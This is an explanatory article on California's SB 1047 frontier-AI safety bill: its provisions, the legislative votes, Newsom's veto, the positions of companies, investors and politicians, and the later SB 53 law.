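# Was Silicon Valley united against California's AI safety bill SB 1047?

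## What was SB 1047, and why is it remembered as Silicon Valley against safety?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

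SB 1047 was unusually contentious for a state software bill. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did more than 130 startup founders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, supported it, as did Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors. People tend to remember that Silicon Valley fought AI safety and won. Whether that is accurate depends in part on what the bill would have required AI companies to do.

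### What the bill required

The scope of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), depends on its definition of a covered model. A model generally qualified if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing for that training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning it trained the model further, came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the operation counts, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation. A startup that spent $5 million on training therefore fell outside the bill, whatever its product did. In June 2024 the staff of one legislative committee said the bill targeted models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

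The bill also targeted extreme harms. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; or other harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if the model merely repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

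Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in terms specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.

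These duties required developers to take reasonable care, the standard used in negligence law, not to guarantee that nothing would go wrong. In judging a developer's care, a court could look at the quality of the protocol, whether the company had followed it, how rigorously the company had investigated the risks, and how all this compared with the practice of firms building similar models. That last factor would have let the standard rise as the industry's practice improved.

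The shutdown duty became notorious as a "kill switch". It applied only to models and copies under the developer's own control, so a company that published a model for anyone to download did not have to be able to shut down the downloaded copies. The duty of reasonable care also covered "derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a model and some altered ones, even in other people's hands. Much of the argument over open-source AI was about this difference between the two duties.

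From January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident such as the theft of a model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

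The bill protected employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. This protection applied to warnings about any dangerous model, including models the rest of the bill did not cover, even if the employer had broken no law. It also applied to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explained that existing law mainly protected people who reported violations of state law. That gave little help to someone worried about a risk that no law yet addressed.

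The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. A penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. Penalties on this scale applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill thus still allowed some enforcement before a model had hurt anyone, since an imminent threat was enough for a penalty and the text did not make court orders conditional on harm.

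### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and it went through ten amended versions before it reached the governor. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a copy of the legislature's dated history, puts the first Senate vote on 21 May at 32 to 1. Three Assembly committees then took it up. The last of them, Appropriations, approved it by 11 to 3 on 15 August, with what THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called "significant amendments". The main ones were these:

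- Lying to the state about a model's design or testing would no longer be perjury. Civil penalties replaced the criminal one.
- The Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, disappeared. A supervisory Board of Frontier Models stayed, with nine members instead of five.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" against critical harm, where the earlier text had asked for "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of it.
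- Fine-tuning a covered model brought a company under the bill only if it spent more than $10 million.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties against developers only after actual harm or in the face of an imminent threat.

Anthropic, one of the frontier developers that the bill would have regulated, had asked for the Division to be eliminated, among other changes. The final text is mostly softer than the June version analyzed by committee staff in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). However, the June version delayed mandatory certification by outside auditors until 2028, while the final text moved annual audits up to 2026.

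The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. For the Assembly vote, CalMatters (2024) instead reported 48 to 15, Ghaffary (2024) 41 to 9, and Wiener's own office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, 49 to 15. The lower counts probably date from when the bill reached the 41 votes it needed, before the remaining members had voted.

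Votes against the bill in the Senate grew from one to nine over the summer, even though the bill became, on balance, milder. But the Assembly roll call does not suggest that legislators from Silicon Valley moved as a group. Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto and Mountain View, voted for the bill, while Evan Low, from the neighbouring district around Cupertino and Sunnyvale, voted against it.

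### Newsom's reasons

Newsom had until the end of September to decide. He told the Los Angeles Times that month that the bill had "divided so many folks", and that on such bills much depended on who had called last.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than their actual risk. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, or more so, and that a law aimed only at large models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used. It would impose strict standards on a large model doing something trivial but none on a smaller one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wrote that any such law should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

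These reasons don't fit well with the story that the veto was a victory over safety rules. Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Taken at face value, his worry about small models is a reason for a law that covers more companies, which is hardly what the startup founders had been asking for. His message does overlap in part with the views of the bill's critics. He opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. A veto message is a governor's public justification, so it cannot show how much the industry's calls influenced him.

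The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate with that margin, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six too few, and the veto stood.

### How the headlines told it

The Markup published an article on 12 August 2024, three days before the Appropriations vote, with a headline that presented the industry as united. It described "Silicon Valley" as trying to "kill" the bill. The opening gave this some support, as the reporter wrote that no other California AI bill that year had drawn more disdain from big technology companies, startup founders and investors. Later, the article gave generous space to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that year and wanted the bill to pass. It also reported that Anthropic would support the bill if Wiener amended it.

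Later that week, The New York Times' *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* said in its summary line that "Silicon Valley companies still worry" about premature regulation. On 29 August, Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) more carefully described "significant tech opposition", which does not rule out support for the bill from other technology companies and workers.

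The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), published on the day of the veto, shows the clearest gap between headline and story. The headline suggests a united bloc, but the article says the bill was "fiercely debated in Silicon Valley" and lists Musk and prominent AI researchers among the supporters, with Meta and OpenAI among the opponents. None of these four reports called the industry united. The impression comes from using "Silicon Valley" to mean its largest companies, which saves space in a headline but leaves out the exceptions.

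Both sides had reasons to encourage the idea that Silicon Valley was united against the bill. For supporters, a contest between the public and a powerful industry made a better story. Hollywood supporters asked Newsom in a letter to stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", and Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations. Opponents had reason to present the industry as a single group under threat. In their letter, startup founders and Y Combinator, a well-known startup incubator, warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", as if the whole industry were on one side.

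### Three different claims

The story as people remember it combines claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that most of the organised industry, meaning the large companies, investors and trade associations, opposed the bill. We can test this by counting the positions on record, and the early count was lopsided. By June, committee staff had listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the supporters they named were advocacy groups.

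The claim that all of Silicon Valley opposed the bill is much bolder, because it covers founders, researchers and ordinary employees as well as corporate lobbyists. A few substantial exceptions are enough to disprove it. Musk is an obvious one, since his company xAI trains frontier models and was likely to be covered by the bill. Kokotajlo is another, though one former employee's position is weak evidence of how his old colleagues felt.

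Finally, a company could oppose SB 1047 without opposing safety rules in general. It could sincerely favour testing and still resist giving the attorney general power to punish it for testing badly. The major AI companies had already promised governments that they would test their models, and the committee staff thought the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers said they followed. But those promises were voluntary, and Wiener argued that a law was needed because nobody knew who would run the companies in five years, or under what pressure to make a profit. In its statement on the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and in the next sentence called regulatory efforts to promote AI safety "critical". Such support was easy to express once the bill was dead, so the companies' conduct in 2025, when Wiener came back with a narrower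 bill, SB 53, is a better test of their sincerity.

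## Which companies and investors opposed the bill, and did they oppose all safety rules?

Most of the organised technology industry opposed SB 1047, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, also opposed it. So did Y Combinator, whose open letter had more than 140 company signatures, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), writing on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund, asked Newsom to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for a veto in a letter.

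Some of these groups probably coordinated. Before the final votes, a coalition of trade associations sent legislators the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*. Weeks later the NVCA repeated parts of it almost word for word, including a warning that the bill would "only hamstring businesses" trying to build defensive AI. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) concluded that the AI industry generally "does not want to be regulated".

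Microsoft told reporters for KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that it had taken no position on the bill, would prefer a federal law, and would keep working with Wiener. The Markup grouped it with the opponents because it, too, had sent lawmakers a long letter. Some smaller organisations also stopped short of outright opposition. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open-source software and models, endorsed Wiener's goals and asked him to change the bill so that it would not harm open-source developers.

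### Lobbying the legislature and the governor

Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill. OpenAI first lobbied California officials in 2024.

The opponents' spending on SB 1047 is harder to establish. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that total also covered dozens of other policies. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported that Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism.

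Very little of that $10 million can have been spent on SB 1047. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* found that Google spent $10.7 million from July to September 2024, of which $9.75 million went to two associations that ran advertisements against proposals to make technology companies pay for news. That left about $1 million for everything else, and Google's disclosure listed more than 30 bills. Wiener said that Google's lobbying against SB 1047 in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave" and that its campaign was mostly online.

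Accounts of the veto often say that the wealthy investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, persuaded Newsom, but the published evidence is uneven. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), by Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte, reported that Conway and Tan fought the bill as it moved through Sacramento, and that opponents hired lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. All three men praised Newsom after the veto, but the article does not describe any of them approaching him directly.

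The case that lobbying swayed Newsom is strongest for Conway, a donor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, said that Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" to kill the bill and that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. But Newsom may not have needed much persuading. That September he told his close friend Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly hurt California's competitiveness.

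### The main objections

Some opponents objected that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse. Y Combinator argued, in a passage that Geek News Central (2024) reproduced, that responsibility for misusing a language model should rest with the people who abuse it. The California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine, and holding the designer "automatically liable" if somebody did.

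The comparison misstates the bill, which required reasonable care, not a guarantee. Wiener also pointed out that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that software contracts usually block such claims when the loss is purely financial. Those contracts would do little to protect a developer from claims by people injured in an attack, who have no contract with it.

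The Chamber had a better point about uncertainty. It was unclear whether publishing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could never rule out that a stranger would retrain it for a weapons project. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh, but developers would have had to decide whether to publish before any court had ruled.

Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this categorically false because perjury requires knowingly lying. Andreessen Horowitz argued that executives would still have to swear to uncertain predictions about risk. The August amendments removed the perjury provision.

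**Harm to open models.** Meta had the most at stake here because it lets anyone download its Llama models. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta vice president Rob Sherman objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and said that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. Wiener answered that the bill did not ban open sourcing and that federal standards officials had already published draft guidance. He argued that legislators would never act if they waited for settled standards.

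The kill switch requirement did not cover downloaded models, but the duty of reasonable care did. That duty was a more serious problem for Meta, because a company cannot recall a model after publishing it, though the effect would have come later. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* treated the danger as serious but noted that the bill would not apply to the Llama models Meta had released that week.

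Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill became law, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill did not become law, but the best open models are now Chinese.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would harm startups. It called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because AI startups routinely had training costs above it, and cited several startups that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train a model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending that much on one training run. The firm also said that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's lower threshold, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning, and the firm was counting models trained from scratch.

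The firm identified one risk that the thresholds could not remove. If the attorney general won a court order to shut down a large model, every startup that had built a product on it would lose access.

In its letter, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly for federal rules. The company supported the goal of developing frontier models safely, but it said that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle risks such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board, but it did not say that any of the duties on developers were unreasonable.

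The letter is less convincing about the federal alternative. In it, OpenAI supported three bills in Congress that, by the company's own description, would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None of that would require a developer to test a model. OpenAI also relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Republican Party had already promised to repeal and which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Yet OpenAI had favoured stricter rules than SB 1047 in 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to the US Senate that the government license powerful models.

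The trade associations also argued that the bill confused a model's size with its danger, so that cheaper models could cause critical harm unchecked. This was close to the main reason Newsom later gave for his veto. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, doubted that anyone really held this view. The associations had put it in writing a month before Newsom did, though they used it to argue against having any bill, while he wanted a different one.

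### Was the bill a plot by big AI companies?

Some opponents suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape a law to burden their competitors. Fortune (2024) described the worry that regulation might serve a few developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, at the expense of everyone else. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle the paperwork, so the bill would handicap startups "to the benefit of big tech".

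Three of the five companies on Fortune's list opposed the bill and Microsoft took no position, so it is hard to see the bill as a plot to benefit the largest developers. Astral Codex Ten said that the companies' opposition proved this theory "exactly wrong". Andreessen Horowitz's letter has the same problem, because it also claimed that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill.

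A law can still favour large companies even if they didn't ask for it. Annual audits and detailed safety protocols would take a smaller share of revenue from a company the size of Google than from a young rival training its first covered model. But few startups in 2024 could spend enough on computing to come under the bill.

### Opponents outside the industry

Several prominent opponents held public office. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill. She thought the bill focused on hypothetical harms and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. But she supported its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. Eight members of Congress from California, including Lofgren and Ro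 Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it.

These politicians represented places that depended on the industry, so their views were not fully independent of it. According to Transformer, Google was a major donor to Lofgren and Khanna. White and Korte reported that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Neither report shows whether Lofgren's arguments were right.

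Academic opponents often had companies of their own. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose criticism Pelosi cited, had founded a startup that Andreessen Horowitz backed. Andrew Ng, who has taught at Stanford and worked at Google, runs an AI investment fund. He told KQED that lawmakers should regulate "concrete risks of actual applications" and leave the underlying technology alone. His position is principled, but it would rule out almost any law about how developers build frontier models, including laws much milder than SB 1047.

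### What the opponents did about later rules

Nearly every opponent said they supported safe AI. In 2025 they had the chance to support SB 53, a binding law with fewer of the features they had criticised.

The version of the bill analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers also had to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Employees who worked on these risks gained whistleblower protection. But the bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be, did not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and contained no general duty of reasonable care that could make a developer liable for misuse by others.

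Wiener had narrowed the bill further to meet his opponents' concerns:

- He dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- He cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- He raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- He removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The large companies responded quite differently this time. Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that Meta and OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. This counts against the idea that these companies would fight any binding rule, but it shows only that they could accept a law that required much less of them.

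OpenAI's acceptance was conditional. A month before SB 53 passed, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code was a serious alternative, since OpenAI said its requirements were similar to those California was discussing. A federal agreement might be much weaker, because the company could negotiate its terms. SB 53 partly met this request by allowing a state agency to designate federal rules that met certain conditions, and OpenAI later praised the law as a path to "harmonization with the federal government".

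The trade associations changed their positions less. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. This was a softer position for the California Chamber, which had said in 2024 that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047. But Tech Policy Press reported that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress later asked Newsom to veto SB 53, and that some of the large AI companies were members of these groups. A company could stay quiet about a bill, or even welcome it, while an association it helped to fund opposed it.

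Andreessen Horowitz comes closest to a general opponent of state safety laws for AI developers. In 2024 it argued that SB 1047 violated the Constitution by burdening interstate trade. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reported that in 2025 the firm's head of AI policy and its chief legal officer made a similar argument about state AI bills in California and New York. New York's main proposal was the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The firm credited SB 53 with some thoughtful provisions for startups. But its basic complaint remained that states should punish harmful uses of AI rather than tell technologists how to build it, and no redrafting of SB 1047 could have met that objection.

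The argument then moved to preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Blocking state laws before Congress has passed a replacement leaves developers with no binding safety rules, though a company can sincerely want one national standard, since even a careful developer would find fifty different safety laws a nuisance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

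Some opponents also moved into election campaigns. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group said it wanted a national framework for AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own super PACs, including one with "tens of millions" of dollars to influence state technology policy, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies.

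The industry's campaign money went to both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

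## What did Anthropic, Elon Musk and other industry supporters say?

Anthropic and Elon Musk were the best-known exceptions to the industry's opposition to SB 1047, but both had reservations. In July 2024, Anthropic refused to support the bill as it stood and asked for large changes. In August, it told Newsom that the amended version was probably worth having. Musk said California "should probably pass" it. A few startups and founders also backed the bill.

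### Anthropic's first letter

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter was headed "support if amended", a formal lobbying position. The company wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" and promised its support only if the committee adopted all its amendments. If the committee adopted only some, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

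Anthropic agreed with Wiener that AI models would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and that private companies did not have enough incentive to prevent this. It also agreed that each frontier developer should have a safety and security protocol. Anthropic had already applied its own version, which it calls a Responsible Scaling Policy, to two product launches. It considered the policy a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

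Anthropic disagreed with Wiener about who should judge these protocols, and when. The bill at that stage allowed the state to sue a developer over an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred, and it created the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to do this well. Its own leaders had spent months drafting their policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new state office with no experience building frontier models could easily demand the wrong precautions.

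Anthropic therefore wanted to drop most enforcement before harm occurred and rely on deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. The state could act against a company that had no protocol, or that ignored or lied about the one it had. It could also step in if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a court would consider whether the developer's protocol had fallen short of best practice and whether this had contributed to the harm. If so, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

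On liability, Anthropic was much closer to Wiener than to the bill's opponents. It used an analogy similar to the California Chamber of Commerce's about an engine designer, but reached the opposite conclusion. Anthropic wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But it argued that a developer can train an AI model to avoid helping with an attack, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

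Deterrence works poorly for very large disasters. A company that has caused thousands of deaths may not have enough money to compensate the victims, and a company that does not believe in the risk has little reason to prepare for it. Anthropic saw it as an advantage that sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", although most of the danger would have been to other people.

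Some of Anthropic's requested changes had little to do with this argument. It wanted to delete the identity checks on large cloud customers because it thought they duplicated federal requirements. It also wanted to delete a rule on uniform pricing for computing and AI models, which it called unrelated to the bill's main goal. Both changes would have suited Amazon, a large cloud provider that had invested in Anthropic, though nothing in the letter shows that Amazon asked for them.

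### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic described the version the committee approved in August as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and comparing the company's main requests with the final text supports this.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill that reached Newsom |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to another state agency |
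| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Limited the largest penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders before any harm |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Did so |
| Remove references to perjury | Did so |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | Set the cost threshold at $10 million |
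| Drop the identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Kept a much broader protection, which included contractors |
| Relax the demand for tests that others could repeat | Still required records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests |

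Anthropic's main complaint in July was that state officials would write standards and then punish companies for missing them. The final bill removed most of that threat. Anthropic did not get the changes it wanted to the cloud, reporting and whistleblower rules, but those mattered less.

Anthropic still worried that audits might bring back the old approach of enforcement before harm. The Government Operations Agency, which inherited some of the Division's powers, could set binding requirements for auditors. Those auditors would check whether a developer had met every requirement of the bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care. Anthropic's best reading was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm, but it found the wording ambiguous.

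### The letter to Newsom

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the second letter, which Anthropic (2024) sent to Newsom on 21 August. He wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" and that parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous".

Anthropic thought the bill's main benefit was that it would require every frontier developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies still had none, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about their test results. Anthropic also thought that linking a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol would push companies to invest in safety research.

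In its letter, Anthropic contradicted several of the opponents' main arguments. It expected companies like itself to be able to manage the bill's burden and said the thresholds would largely exempt smaller companies, which Andreessen Horowitz had denied. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that federal rules might be best in theory, but it doubted Congress would act in time because it thought serious misuse could begin within one to three years.

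Anthropic's points are strong evidence that the industry was not united, because the company would have had to obey the law. They are weaker evidence that every frontier developer could have complied easily, because Anthropic already had a protocol and staff to run it. Complying would have been harder for a rival starting from nothing.

But Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He set out the pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision", and asked the state to avoid overreach if the bill became law. He also criticised the bill's supporters, who he thought had made the opposition worse by paying too little attention to needless burdens until very late. When Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shared the letter online, he wrote that it "isn't an endorsement" but a view of the bill's costs and benefits, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's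 AI Bill*.

Many reports made Anthropic sound keener than this. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) said in its opening sentence that the company had "announced its support", though it later mentioned reservations. In July, Anthropic had offered to support the bill fully if it got every change it wanted. It got about half of them and stopped short of supporting the bill.

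### Cited by both sides

Earlier in August, supporters of the bill had treated Anthropic as an opponent. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours AI regulation, said in its press release *Poll* that "major tech companies like Anthropic" were lobbying against the bill. It reported that, of 1,000 California voters it surveyed on 4 and 5 August, 69 percent wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 percent agreed with "Anthropic's proposed framework" of holding companies liable only after a catastrophe.

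Anthropic's framework differed slightly from that, because it let the state act earlier against dishonest companies and imminent dangers. Saying that Anthropic was lobbying against the bill's passage was also misleading, since the company had promised to support a version that would still have made developers share liability for catastrophes. But Daniel Colson, the institute's director, was right to accuse Anthropic of trying to "water it down", because almost every change the company requested would have made the bill less demanding.

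After the second letter, supporters began to cite Anthropic as an ally. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted Anthropic's judgment of the bill's benefits and named prominent scientists who wanted it to pass. After the veto, the bill's sponsors said Anthropic had considered the bill good on balance, but did not mention the company's doubts. Fortune's report on the veto instead emphasised that Anthropic had been heavily involved in keeping burdensome requirements out of the final text.

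These descriptions are less contradictory than they look, because Anthropic weakened the bill and then said the weaker version was probably good. Whether Anthropic helped depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the original bill had no chance of becoming law, the company gave up little by asking for a milder one. Newsom vetoed the milder bill anyway, so it is hard to argue that the concessions achieved much.

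### Anthropic's support for SB 53

Anthropic was much less hesitant the following year. On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and encouraged California to pass it. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, days before the legislature's deadline.

Anthropic said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047, and wrote that SB 53 relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Amodei told KQED that SB 1047 had "a good idea at the heart of it", but that requiring companies to comply with "all these precise tests" would have been too rigid in such a fast-moving field. He said the company had "mixed feelings" about the bill at the time.

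This is harsher than what Anthropic wrote in 2024, and it fits the July version of SB 1047 better than the final one. In his letter to Newsom, Amodei praised the amended bill for leaving the details of each protocol to the company, and said his worries about innovation had been "greatly reduced". The final version would have required detailed test records, but each developer would have chosen its own tests.

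SB 53 also allowed 15 days to report most serious incidents and left contractors out of its whistleblower protections, both of which Anthropic had sought without success in 2024. It required none of the audits that had worried the company.

But SB 53 lacked the liability rule at the centre of Anthropic's proposal. In August 2024 Amodei had named "incentives to make safety and security plans effective" as one of three essential elements of any good law. He warned that, with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53's fines for breaking a published plan do not solve this problem, because a company can avoid them by promising little. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it suggested improvements such as more detail about safety tests but did not ask for liability, apparently because it preferred a modest law to another veto.

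Anthropic also had little to lose by endorsing SB 53. It said the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company that already pays for safety work benefits when its rivals must do the same. SB 53 was therefore easier for Anthropic to support than it would have been for a company with no safety plan, though that doesn't make the endorsement insincere.

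### Elon Musk's post

Musk wrote about SB 1047 on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly passed it. He said it was "a tough call" that would upset some people (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*), but that "all things considered, I think California should probably pass" the bill. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, he gave as his reason that he had been "an advocate for AI regulation" for over 20 years, just as he favoured regulating any technology that might endanger the public.

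The headlines dropped the "probably". Even so, Musk went further than Anthropic, because he said what legislators should do.

Some people in the industry suspected Musk of supporting the bill out of self-interest. In a post that Binance republished, Ari Paul, the founder of the investment firm BlockTower Capital, accused Musk of finishing his data centre and then seeking a "regulatory moat" to keep out competitors. Musk's AI company, xAI, had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. But SB 1047 would have given xAI little protection from competitors. It mainly regulated the training and release of models, so xAI's next covered model would have faced the same rules as everyone else's. The bill also did not cover smaller developers, and xAI's strongest competitors, such as Google, could afford to comply.

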